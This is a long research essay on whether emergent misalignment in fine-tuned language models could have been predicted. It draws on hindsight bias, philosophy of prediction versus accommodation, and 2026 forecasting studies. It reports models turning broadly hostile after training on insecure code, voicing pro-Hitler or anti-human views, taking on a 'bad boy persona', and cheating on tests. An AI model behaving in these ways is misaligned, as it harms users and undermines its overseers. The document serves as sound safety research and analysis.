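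Asking people to explain how things could have turned out otherwise reduces hindsight bias more than telling them to ignore what they know, which does little. Slovic and Fischhoff reduced the bias this way without removing it, and Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, reduced it among neuropsychologists by asking for a reason in favour of each possible diagnosis. But asking for too many alternatives can make the bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked some people for two thoughts about alternative outcomes and others for ten. Hindsight bias grew among those asked for ten. They found ten hard to produce and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched.

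Suppose that GPT-4o had written insecure code after fine-tuning but otherwise behaved as before. The explanation for that result would have sounded just as natural as the one about personas. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, gives most of that explanation in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview recorded in the summer of 2026. He says that neural networks can learn very specific, almost memorised behaviours, such as writing insecure code when asked for code and changing nothing else.

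### Hypotheses, analyses and streetlights

Hindsight bias is a fault of judgement. Even a researcher who accurately remembers how surprised they were can produce a misleading result by the way they choose and report their analyses.

Norbert Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) describes one such practice, hypothesising after the results are known, in which researchers present a hypothesis they drew from the results as though they had formed it beforehand. Forming hypotheses from results is normal and useful, but hiding the order of events is wrong. Wang and colleagues say they read the texts that activated their toxic persona feature before they named it, so this was not HARKing. It would have been if they had opened their paper with the hypothesis that a toxic persona drives emergent misalignment and presented the steering experiments as its first test.

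Li and colleagues come closer to overstating how predictable emergent misalignment was. They call it "expected generalization" and say that one can predict it before training. They also cite the original discovery and describe it as accidental, so they aren't concealing anything, but a hurried reader could still think that somebody had expected it.

*The Garden of Forking Paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a less visible problem. A researcher can analyse the same data in many reasonable ways and may choose one after seeing the data, without being dishonest or even realising that they made a choice. The result can be spurious even if they ran only one analysis and had the hypothesis from the start, because different data would have led them to a different analysis.

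The streetlight effect is named after an old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them elsewhere. Unlike with the other two faults, the findings may be genuine. The mistake is to assume that nothing important lies outside the lit area. In interpretability, the lit area includes the traits already named, the layer that already has a trained sparse autoencoder, and the prompts that already draw out bad answers.

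The shared misalignment direction illustrates the danger. Li and colleagues extracted directions from versions of the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct that they fine-tuned on different datasets. The directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, much as Soligo and colleagues had found in other models. The average between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28% instead of falling. Someone who studied only advice datasets in this model would have found a shared direction each time and could easily have mistaken it for a universal one.

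### Six hundred ways to find a match

Some arithmetic shows how quickly the choices multiply. Imagine a researcher who wants an internal signal that separates misaligned models from aligned ones. The model has 40 layers. The researcher has 5 candidate directions, for traits such as harmlessness or honesty, and 3 ways to summarise the activations, for example the average, the maximum and the value at the last token. That makes

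40 × 5 × 3 = 600 possible analyses.

Suppose none of the candidates is related to misalignment, but each of the 600 analyses has a 1% chance of appearing to separate the misaligned models from the others. We would then expect 600 × 0.01 = 6 spurious matches. If the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. A researcher who already knows which models are misaligned can then report the layer, direction and summary that separate them best, and a chance match will look like a real finding.

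The analyses are not independent. Each layer adds its output to what the previous layers produced, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, and different summaries of the same activations tend to give similar results. This correlation leaves the expected number of matches at 6, because expected values add up whether or not the events are related, but it makes the matches cluster. In the extreme case, where all 600 analyses always give the same result, there is a 1% chance of 600 matches and a 99% chance of none. If the 600 instead form 20 independent blocks of 30 identical analyses, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and any match comes with at least 29 others.

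When analyses are correlated, a researcher is less likely to find a spurious result, but a spurious result is more convincing if one does appear. A signal that shows up in 30 similar analyses looks robust, but it may be one coincidence counted 30 times.

The distance measure of Li and colleagues illustrates such choices. Their average correlation of −0.73 uses the best layer in each case and is based on groups of prompts. They sorted 822 prompts by distance, put at most 20 in each group, and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes much of the scatter among individual prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is presumably weaker. They chose the 822 from a pool of 2,000 because a smaller model, instructed to be evil, had given harmful answers to them.

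The correlation appears across many layers, and the paper also reports results for the unfiltered pool and for other distance measures. Before fine-tuning, the correlation is much weaker, averaging −0.07. A lucky choice of layer is therefore a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

One alternative distance measure reversed the result. Li and colleagues normally measure the angle between two lists of activations. When they also tried straight-line distance on a Gemma model trained on insecure code, prompts farther from the training data got worse answers. They explain that this model's activations differ a lot in length but very little in angle, so straight-line distance mostly reflects length. That is plausible, but they gave this explanation after seeing the reversal. A forecaster with only the starting model would have had to choose between the two measures without knowing which one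 gave the expected sign.

### Choosing what counts as misaligned

Researchers have the same freedom in defining the behaviour that an internal signal is supposed to match. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) and *Position* (2026) both count an answer as misaligned if the judge's score for alignment is below 30 out of 100. However, the sycophancy study discards answers with a coherence score under 30, while *Position* requires a score above 50.

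*Position* reports on models fine-tuned on harmless data, including one trained on aesthetic preferences. Of that model's 1,200 answers to the eight usual questions, 918 were coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned, which is 5.88% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers. *Position* describes this as emergent misalignment without any malicious data. The same model would count as safe under the 6% alarm threshold that Nghiem and colleagues use for their monitor. Anyone who knows what an internal signal indicates can choose the definition of emergent misalignment that agrees with it, even without bad intentions.

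The choice of prompts leaves similar room for hindsight. The original study had eight main questions and another 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance, and models gave fewer misaligned answers to the 48. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee observed that the rate on these was around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues replied that the exact size of the effect was not very important, since they wanted to show that it existed, and they added results for GPT-4.1, which had higher rates on the same questions. Their reply is fair for a claim that the effect exists, but size matters more for a forecast, because its success may depend on whether the measured rate is above or below a threshold.

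The judge can also be wrong. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a model fine-tuned on fiction. Many of the answers that the judge marked as misaligned were only written in the style of a story. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, and that a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour. They score eight behaviours separately and compare each model with one trained on matched harmless data. This makes it harder to mistake a loss of ability for misalignment, but it also gives a researcher eight results to choose from instead of one.

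Knowledge of the answer can also enter through a forecaster's instructions. In one prompt, Chen and colleagues tell a language model that research has identified four drivers of emergent misalignment and ask it to rate the data on each. Two of the drivers are whether the data teach a coherent bad character and whether the bad behaviour looks intentional rather than incompetent. This is sensible for a tool that developers will use on new datasets, since a forecaster should use everything known at the time. But nobody could have written that prompt in January 2025. If it succeeds on insecure code, that shows how well later researchers summarised the effect, but it is little evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

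### The survey before publication

Fischhoff and Beyth could measure hindsight bias because they had asked their question before the outcome was known. Evans and his co-authors did something similar by surveying researchers who did not know their results, according to Evans's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*. The respondents judged how surprising each possible experimental result on a long list would be. The list included the real results among other plausible ones. Overall, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

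This survey is the best record of what people expected beforehand, but it lacks detail. Neither the announcement, as thezvi quotes it, nor the interview with 80,000 Hours gives the number of respondents, the rating scale or the average scores, and Evans calls it "a little survey" in the interview. Later papers still rely on it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by Turner and colleagues (2025) cites a pre-publication survey of experts as evidence that the effect was highly unexpected. Soligo's talk calls the survey preregistered, but Evans does not call it that in the announcement or the interview. The word may come from the study's 48 preregistered test questions.

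Mixing the real results with invented ones was a good design, because it kept respondents from guessing which result had prompted the survey. Respondents also did not have to name the outcome themselves, and it still surprised them. Their ratings of the invented results would help to interpret this, because if they found nearly everything on the list surprising, their surprise at the real results would be weaker evidence that those results were hard to predict.

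The survey covered researchers who relied on general knowledge. It had no comparison group that could inspect GPT-4o's activations or features, so it doesn't show that interpretability tools would have helped. It shows only that such tools wouldn't need to be very accurate to improve on the researchers' predictions.

The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment did not foresee it either. According to Jan Betley's account, reproduced by thezvi, they had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. The first clue came when they asked the models, without using any interpretability tool, whether they were aligned with human values. The models gave themselves lower scores than expected, so the researchers checked whether the scores were accurate.

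### Whether anybody could have foreseen it

After the announcement, some people replied that the result was unsurprising, since the researchers had deliberately trained the model to act against its users. Evans answered one of them by pointing to the survey. The critic accepted this but said he disagreed with the researchers surveyed. His position was reasonable, because a group of experts can miss something that others could have foreseen. They may have been the wrong experts, or have spent only a few minutes on the question. A single surprise is also weak evidence about how well people predict the results of fine-tuning in general.

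Anyone who makes this reply, though, needs to find a person who stated the expectation beforehand, or a method that would have produced it from what was known then. In the 2026 interview, Evans says he knows of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalization.

Thezvi records a few people who say they expected emergent misalignment. One of them, Colin Fraser, had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would affect others in unpredictable ways, but the result still surprised him. Thezvi counts this prediction as correct but gives it little credit. That seems right, because the prediction fits a model that becomes timid as well as it fits one that becomes malicious. Another commentator, Teortaxes, said the result did not surprise him in retrospect. He was unusually candid in adding that, by default, he would have expected a general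 loss of ability and a habit of offering to hack things when asked about code. That expectation was wrong in an informative way, because it stayed close to the subject of the training data.

The *Peer Review File* contains a more specific possible example. In the first round of review, a referee described the study as dealing with "an unexpected generalisation effect". The same referee later argued that it "isn't surprising" that narrow training can undo a model's refusals well beyond the subject of the data, given an earlier finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues. Their paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), had reported that removing one direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing harmful requests. Hindsight bias alone can't explain the referee's change, because the referee knew the result both times and had already asked about the refusal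 direction in the first report.

If emergent misalignment were a loss of refusals, as the referee argued, then models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests should show it at least as strongly. The study included such models as controls, and they did not. A forecaster who relied on the referee's theory would therefore have worried about the dataset of harmful requests, which was the wrong one. Betley and colleagues cited the control result in their reply, and added that refusing a dangerous request is different from volunteering malice in answer to a harmless one.

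The controls are a good test of any claim that the effect was obvious. Someone who says that training on bad code would obviously make a model bad has to explain why the same code caused so little misalignment when the user had asked for insecure code. Evans similarly argues that a good theory should explain most of the findings, including why small changes to the data prevent the misalignment and why lists of numbers can cause it.

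Li and colleagues make the most developed case that emergent misalignment could have been foreseen, because their procedure needs only the starting model and the data. But their distances rank test prompts within a model that is already misaligned, and all 12 of their main combinations use datasets that other researchers had already shown to cause the effect. In the main version of the measure, they read the activations at the last token of each training prompt, before the assistant's answer begins, so the answers don't affect the distance. A developer would therefore get identical readings for two medical datasets with the same questions, even if one contains sound advice and the other harmful advice.

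## Whether a successful prediction counts for more than a good fit

Every detailed explanation of emergent misalignment came after the result. That is a weakness only if a theory gains less support from results that were already known than from results it predicted, a view called predictivism. In the crudest version, which considers only whether the theory or the result came first, the persona explanation gains no support from fitting the insecure-code experiment. Few philosophers still defend that version, and later ones allow more support for explanations that came after the result.

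The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, so such a success showed the theory was true. John Stuart Mill answered that these successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a case that favours Whewell, in which a scientist pretends to have predicted data she already had. Most people would call this dishonest, but it is hard to see what she would gain by lying if a good fit were worth as much as a prediction.

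### When a result was known and whether anyone used it

Mercury's orbit is the usual example against using dates to decide what counts as a prediction. Astronomers knew well before general relativity that the orbit shifts slightly in a way that Newton's theory of gravity did not explain. Einstein's theory gave the right shift, and physicists took this as strong support even though the observation was old. On the usual account, Einstein had not used the observation to build his theory. Most philosophers therefore ask whether a theory's author used a result to build it, rather than when someone first observed the result. They say that a theory accommodates a result if its author designed it to fit that result, and predicts the result if it fits without having been designed to.

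Ronald Giere went too far in concluding that accommodated results are no evidence at all. He reasoned that facts used to build a theory had no chance of refuting it. In an example from Colin Howson, someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, finds that 300 are black, and concludes that about 30% of the tickets are black. They built this hypothesis from the data, and the data support it very well. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that scientists often revise a successful theory to fit one more result. By Giere's rule, the improved theory would have no support even from the old results, since its author designed it to fit those too, while the original, worse theory would keep all its support.

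John Worrall's account keeps what is right in Giere's idea. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of each colour. A physicist can find the wavelength of sodium light by shining it through two slits and measuring the spacing of the light and dark fringes. The fringes then support a particular value, but only for someone who already accepts that light is a wave, which Worrall calls conditional confirmation. They give little support to the wave theory itself, since a different spacing would just have given a different wavelength. If the physicist then uses the same wavelength to predict a new experiment correctly, the wave theory gains support as well.

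Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, discusses two historical cases. Philip Gosse believed that the Earth was only thousands of years old, and explained fossils by saying that God had created them to look ancient. Fossils give a creationist a reason to accept Gosse's version, but they give nobody else a reason to become a creationist. John Adams also defended a theory against facts that seemed to contradict it, by adding an unseen planet to Newton's account to explain the irregular motion of Uranus. But his addition implied that there was a planet to find, and Newton's theory gained real support when Johann Galle found Neptune with a telescope.

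Alan Musgrave objected to making a result's support for a theory depend on whether a scientist used the result to build it. Two scientists might arrive at the same theory, one using a certain result and the other not, and it would be odd if the result supported the theory for only one of them. Worrall replies that support depends on whether anyone needs the result to reach the theory. This may be easy to establish in a mature science, but Choi points out that in a young field one can find a theoretical reason for almost any choice afterwards, so it is hard to tell which choices needed the data. Interpretability is surely a young field in this sense.

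The general claim of the persona explanation is that bad data strengthen a character the model had already learned. Wang and colleagues used nine misaligned models to choose the feature that represents this character. On Worrall's account, the feature's high activity in those nine models gives that choice only conditional support, which depends on already accepting the general claim. The feature also became more active after training on coding answers that cheat on tests. That dataset played no part in choosing the feature, so the increase supports the general claim too, though the researchers already suspected that cheating might have wider effects.

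### Reasons to distrust a theory built to fit

Most predictivists now value a successful prediction as a sign of something else, not for its own sake. Patrick Maher thinks it is a sign of a reliable method. In his example, one person writes down 100 coin tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Another watches the same 99 tosses, writes them down, and then guesses the last. Both expect heads on the hundredth toss, but only the first person's expectation deserves much trust, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. Both people then seem equally believable about the hundredth toss. Lange concludes that our trust should depend on whether something ties the results together, which a successful prediction suggests when the pattern isn't obvious.

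The most useful reason for a field full of adjustable methods comes from Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. Data contain errors, so a theory that fits them perfectly has probably fitted some of the errors as well. This is overfitting, and it makes the theory worse on new data. A formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike estimates how well a model will predict:

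score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a simple curve with 2 parameters has a log probability of −50, and a wiggly one with 12 parameters has −45. The wiggly curve fits better, but its score is lower, at −57 compared with −52 for the simple curve.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine Penny, who builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie, who builds hers on all of it. If the two propose the same theory, or if one can calculate both theories' scores, it doesn't matter who predicted what. Penny's success matters when an outsider can't see the theories or how she and Annie built them, because it suggests that Penny didn't overfit. Readers of interpretability research are often in nearly that position, because they can see the final feature or direction but can't count the adjustable choices behind it.

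Even a full count might not settle the matter for neural networks. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses how machine learning researchers distinguish benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still does well on new data, from the catastrophic kind. Benign overfitting is puzzling if one expects simpler models to generalize better. It weakens the case for distrusting a method because it has many parameters, but researchers still need to try the method on new data to learn which kind of overfitting has happened.

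Peter Lipton worries that scientists who accommodate known data may fudge their theory to make it fit. Chemists once held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When it turned out that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. The repair fits the observation but clashes with everything else known about weight. Lipton argues that a repair's history matters even when readers can judge the repair itself, because scientists judge their own repairs badly, so the fact that they made one to fit the data is a warning. The persona explanation may include such a repair, for the misaligned but incoherent models where the toxic persona feature was only weakly active. Wang and colleagues had some evidence that a different effect was at work there, but they suggested it after seeing the readings.

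Deborah Mayo replaces the question of design with one about the test. A test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it had the hypothesis been false:

severity = 1 − P(hypothesis passes | hypothesis is false)

A teacher who reports the average of a class's exam scores has built that claim entirely from the data, but it could hardly fit the scores if it were false. By contrast, one study compared many aspects of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. Some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance, so finding one was not a severe test. The same is true of the imaginary search through 600 analyses. A match in a single analysis chosen beforehand would have been much less likely to occur by chance.

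Mayo's account seems the most helpful of these for judging explanations of emergent misalignment, because a reader can partly check how severely an explanation was tested. Steering with a feature can fail, so when it works, the feature has passed some test, even if the researchers chose it already knowing the answer. How severe that test was depends on how many features the researchers tried and what they would have accepted as success.

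### The case for accommodation

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason deserves the credit. A lucky guess gets no extra support from having been made before the data were seen. Howson made a similar argument using probability. A theory with its free parameter fixed is more specific than the same theory with the parameter left open, so it can't be more probable. If two theories start out equally probable, and one has to fix a parameter to fit the result, that one will end up no more probable than the other. It is penalized for the extra assumption, regardless of whether the theory or the result came first.

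Dellsén goes further and argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own. Scientists who have announced a prediction have a motive to make the data agree with it, by fraud or by fooling themselves. Scientists who are still looking for a hypothesis can fit it to whatever they find, so they have less reason to tamper. Accommodated data are therefore more likely to be accurate. Dellsén works out the effect with a rule for updating on uncertain data, where H is the hypothesis and D the statement that the data are as reported:

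new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D)

Suppose a hypothesis H has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.2 if they aren't. A reader who is 98% sure that some accommodated data are accurate should give H a probability of 0.788. If the data were predicted instead, and the reader is only 90% sure they are accurate, the probability should be 0.74.

Scientists do have a motive to make their data match their predictions. Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance predicted a ratio of 3 to 1 between yellow and green peas, and he reported 3.01 to 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher concluded that somebody, perhaps an assistant, had falsified most of Mendel's data. But Dellsén accepts that prediction may also have the advantages that Maher or Lange describe. He thinks that both sorts of advantage are usually present and that there is no obvious way to tell which is greater,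 so he doesn't claim that accommodation is better overall.

Choi replies that the advantage Dellsén claims for accommodation disappears if researchers record their prediction and plan of analysis before collecting the data. They then have little room to manipulate the results, and journals that require such plans often require the raw data too, which helps expose fabrication. Choi also doubts that accommodated data are as free of manipulation as Dellsén suggests, since researchers prefer some hypotheses to others even when they are free to choose. The reply depends on enforcement, and Choi concedes that researchers often depart from their recorded plans and that fraud is caught through the published data rather than the plan.

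Fraud is probably the lesser concern for emergent misalignment, at least with open models and published datasets, where others can repeat the training. Dellsén himself says it may be reasonable to regard data as almost certainly accurate when others could very easily check them. Self-deception is harder to rule out, because someone has to choose the judge and the threshold for misalignment, and a forecaster who also scores the outcome has the motive Dellsén describes.

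### What a late explanation can still earn

If it matters whether a result was used to build an explanation, but not which came first, an explanation written in 2026 can still get full credit for a prediction about a dataset that played no part in building it. The dataset may already have been tested, but in practice an untested one is by far the safest choice. A researcher who knows a result may shape a theory to fit it without noticing, and others can't easily detect this. If the researcher finished the theory before the result existed, the date is evidence that the result wasn't used.

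A dataset that wasn't used to build a theory isn't always a good test of it. Mario Alai, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, says the result should also be improbable beforehand and differ in kind from the data that went into the theory. Both are matters of degree. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on bad gardening advice and it becomes broadly misaligned. The persona explanation would have predicted this, but so would anyone who had noticed that bad advice usually has this effect. A better test would use data that look harmless but cause misalignment, or data that look dangerous but don't cause it.

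### Simulator theory

Simulator theory, which a writer using the name janus set out in 2022, is a harder case because it is older than emergent misalignment. It holds that a language model that has learned to continue text can imitate the many kinds of people who might have written it, and that the helpful assistant is only one of these characters. On this view, fine-tuning changes which characters the model is likely to play. Its defenders now say that emergent misalignment strongly confirms the theory. They think code with undisclosed security holes suggests a malicious author or an internet troll, so fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to play such a character on any subject.

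The theory dates from 2022, so it could not have been built to fit a result from 2025, and it is eligible for credit for predicting that result. But it deserves the credit only if it implied the result, and it leaves open what kind of programmer a model trained on insecure code would imitate. Careless programmers also write insecure code, and a model that imitated one would make more mistakes, but we would have no reason to expect it to say that AIs should rule the world.

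A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Treat fine-tuning as if the model were inferring who wrote the examples, and suppose that it starts by thinking a careless author nine times as likely as a malicious one. The malicious author writes insecure code 90% of the time, and the careless one does so with probability q. After n insecure examples, the odds of a malicious author against a careless one are

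(1/9) × (0.9/q)ⁿ

If q is 0.5, the malicious author is twice as likely as the careless one after five examples. If q is 0.95, each further example makes the careless author more likely, and after 6,000 examples the malicious author's probability is close to zero. Real training is more complicated, and there are more than two possible authors. But simulator theory doesn't supply a value for anything like q, and someone applying the theory in January 2025 would have needed one.

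In Worrall's terms, the insecure-code result was used to fix a free parameter. People who already accept simulator theory can learn from the result which character the data favoured, but it supports the theory itself less than its defenders claim. The theory deserves some credit for the breadth of the effect, which follows fairly naturally from the idea that training can change the character a model plays as well as its skills. It also explains the educational control well, since a helpful assistant would write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, but that explanation came after the experiment.

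Defenders of simulator theory also point to a later experiment by Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for insecure code. Asked for its views on gender roles, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should answer in "a bad boy persona". Defenders had expected a troll, and they put the odds against this happening by chance at at least a thousand to one. But the prediction should be compared with those of rival theories, and any theory on which the model takes on a bad character would also predict such a passage. If a rival theory made the passage half as probable, it would favour simulator theory by only two to one. The answers from the original study were also public by then, so defenders may have got the idea of a troll from them. They could make a stronger case by predicting, before anyone trains a model on a new dataset, which character the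 training will bring out and what that character will do on other subjects.

### Predicting behaviour without explaining it

Even a successful prediction from a theory doesn't show that the theory is true. Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, made successful new predictions, and critics have argued that some of the assumptions behind the prediction of Neptune were false. In interpretability, the clearest example comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. (This is a different group from the one that measured distances between prompts and training data.)

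Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to judge strings of parentheses. A model could get every training example right by following either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. The string "())(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule, because its first three symbols include two closing parentheses and only one opening one. The researchers kept strings like this out of the training data and used 1,000 of them to test which rule each model had learned.

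They then looked for a sign of the rule in how the models processed ordinary strings. An attention head gives each earlier symbol a weight, and some heads consistently separated the positions where closing parentheses were ahead from those where they were not. Models with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. The pattern added information beyond the models' size and training settings, and similar measurements could also predict the rule in held-out models.

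Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that these heads carry out the nesting rule, by making every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols, which erases the pattern. Models whose heads always attend more to the positions that break the rule then followed it less well, as expected. But the change improved rule-following in models with a second type of head, whose preference depends on how the string ends. These heads had been interfering with the rule, even though they were just as good a sign of it. The researchers suspect that they are a by-product of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

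A second experiment used 79 models that turned English statements into questions. Again, an attention pattern on familiar sentences predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to unfamiliar ones, but erasing the pattern changed almost nothing.

These predictions differ from forecasts about fine-tuning because the researchers read models that had already finished training. They also knew both candidate rules and could check the behaviour of large groups of similar models, whereas nobody has hundreds of versions of GPT-4o with known faults. Still, the study shows that a pattern read from a model can predict its behaviour even when the natural account of the pattern's causal role is wrong. The researchers treat the nesting pattern as a useful part of a scientific model of the network, whether or not it is the mechanism.

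The opposite mistake is possible too. Erasing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. A researcher who tested only familiar strings could have dismissed heads that mattered a great deal on unfamiliar ones. A steering experiment on the usual misalignment questions could likewise be a poor guide to a feature's role on other prompts.

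Causal knowledge can still help with prediction. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on unfamiliar ones better than other features did. A developer also needs causal knowledge to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a developer wanted to stop a model from following the nesting rule and erased the second type of head because it predicted the rule so well. The model would have followed the rule more closely. If a developer only has to decide whether to release a model trained in the usual way, a reading that has predicted well on similar models may be enough. It is a much less reliable guide to repairing that model or to what will happen when the training method changes.

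## Forecasts from internal representations before training

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues measured the internal representations of models that had finished training. A developer who wants to fix a dataset before using it needs measurements from the starting model. Four studies from 2026 attempted predictions from such measurements, and each predicted something better than chance. But one study fitted its predictions to the trained model's scores, and another left room to adjust its predictions. None predicted whether a dataset would cause emergent misalignment on the kind of questions that Betley and colleagues asked.

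### Adding the data to the starting model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to imitate fine-tuning without changing any weights. (They are not the OpenAI group that found the toxic persona feature.) They run the starting model on each of the n training examples and record the activations at the last token, hᵢ, in every layer. For each layer, they take the average:

m = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

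Then they put a test question to the starting model and add a multiple of this average to its activations a, again in every layer:

a′ = a + α m

The predicted rate of a behaviour is the share of the resulting answers that show it.

This is steering with an unusual vector. Most steering vectors are the difference between two averages, which removes whatever the two sets of text have in common. Nothing is subtracted from m, so it contains the format and subject of the data along with any trace of a hidden trait. Wang, Xu and colleagues rely on a large enough α to bring out the trace. They have some evidence that the trace exists. When they converted activations into token probabilities, text from a dataset with a hidden liking for New York City made the city's name more probable than neutral text did, though only later in the text.

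Their main tests used datasets of this kind. To make one, researchers tell a model that it loves pandas, for example, and have it do something unrelated, such as continuing lists of numbers. They filter out every example that seems to refer to pandas. A model trained on what remains can still come to prefer pandas, an effect known as subliminal learning. Wang, Xu and colleagues used similar datasets for New York City, the United Kingdom and Ronald Reagan, made of ordinary requests and replies. They then asked the model for its favourite animal, place or leader and counted the answers that mentioned the target. These are the rates for Qwen3-14B:

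| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third has the right direction but is badly wrong as a probability. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gave a similar result for pandas, with a prediction of 23.2% and an actual rate of 63.4%.

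The prediction for New York City is in the wrong direction, which Wang, Xu and colleagues call an anomaly and leave to future work. The way they chose α may explain the error. They tried values from 0 to 8 and, according to the main text, kept "the best result". The appendix describes this as the largest value at which the model still wrote coherently, chosen to bring out the trait as strongly as possible. Because α = 0 gives the starting rate, choosing the value that brings out the trait most strongly can't produce a prediction that the rate will fall.

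Wang, Xu and colleagues do not seem to have used "the best result" to mean the prediction closest to the actual outcome, at least in the safety tests described below. Selecting predictions that way would have made them worthless as forecasts. For two datasets with actual rates of 41.85% and 44.85%, they reported predictions of 47.25% and 52.10% from α = 2, although α = 1 would have given closer predictions of 43.25% and 46.90%.

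They also set a threshold, which varied with the model and the task, and treated the method as having predicted nothing if the predicted shift was smaller. Under this rule, the method flagged none of the neutral versions of the four datasets, which was correct for three of them. But the neutral data for New York City reduced the preference from 75.8% to 0.8%. The biased data had almost the same effect, which the method also missed, so the fall probably came from something the two datasets share.

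The estimates of size are poor for a simpler reason, which is that an average doesn't grow with the number of examples. With α = 1, four examples from the Reagan dataset gave a predicted rate of 15.6%, and 256 examples gave 16.6%. The actual fine-tuning used 8,747. The method therefore needs few examples, but its formula has no term for how long or how intensively the model will train, so the single number α has to stand in for the whole training recipe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that these factors can determine whether emergent misalignment appears at all.

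Wang, Xu and colleagues also used the insecure code and secure control from the original emergent misalignment study. They measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to 200 jailbreak prompts, with ten answers to each, rather than asking the open-ended questions that revealed the effect. Qwen3-14B's rate was 40.75% before training. It rose to 45.40% after training on insecure code (44.85% predicted) and to 47.85% after training on secure code (45.05% predicted).

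Both predictions have the right direction and are close in size. But a developer would have concluded from them that the two datasets were about equally risky. That was true for jailbreaks in this experiment but not for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues had already distinguished the two problems, since their models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the method would have predicted the original effect. Asking the eight usual questions with the code data added would have been an easy way to test this.

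There is also some doubt about what the added vector does. If it pushes the model where training would, subtracting it should push the model the other way. But for a set of harmless instructions on safety topics, the sign of the vector seems not to have mattered much. Adding twice the average raised the unsafe rate to 47.25%, and subtracting twice the average raised it to 48.00%. Harmless instructions on other topics came closer to the expected pattern, since subtracting their average left the rate about where it started. Random vectors lowered the rate to 35.68%, so not every disturbance raises it.

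The method saves only a modest amount of time on datasets this small. On one processor, the panda prediction took about 7 minutes and the fine-tuning it replaced took about 42, so a developer could simply train the model and test it. The method would be more useful for a large training run, but its insensitivity to the amount of training would also matter more there.

### Ranking the side effects of a value

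In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) try to predict, before training, how teaching a model one value will strengthen or weaken others. Companies train models to follow lists of such values, which might include honesty about uncomfortable truths or respect for a user's choices. This is a narrower question, and the researchers leave themselves less freedom in answering it.

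The study started with 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Existing preference data covered 49 of them well enough to train on. The four starting models, two from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family, had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each was trained on one value at a time, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request and trains the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. This produced 49 × 4 × 2 = 392 trained models to compare.

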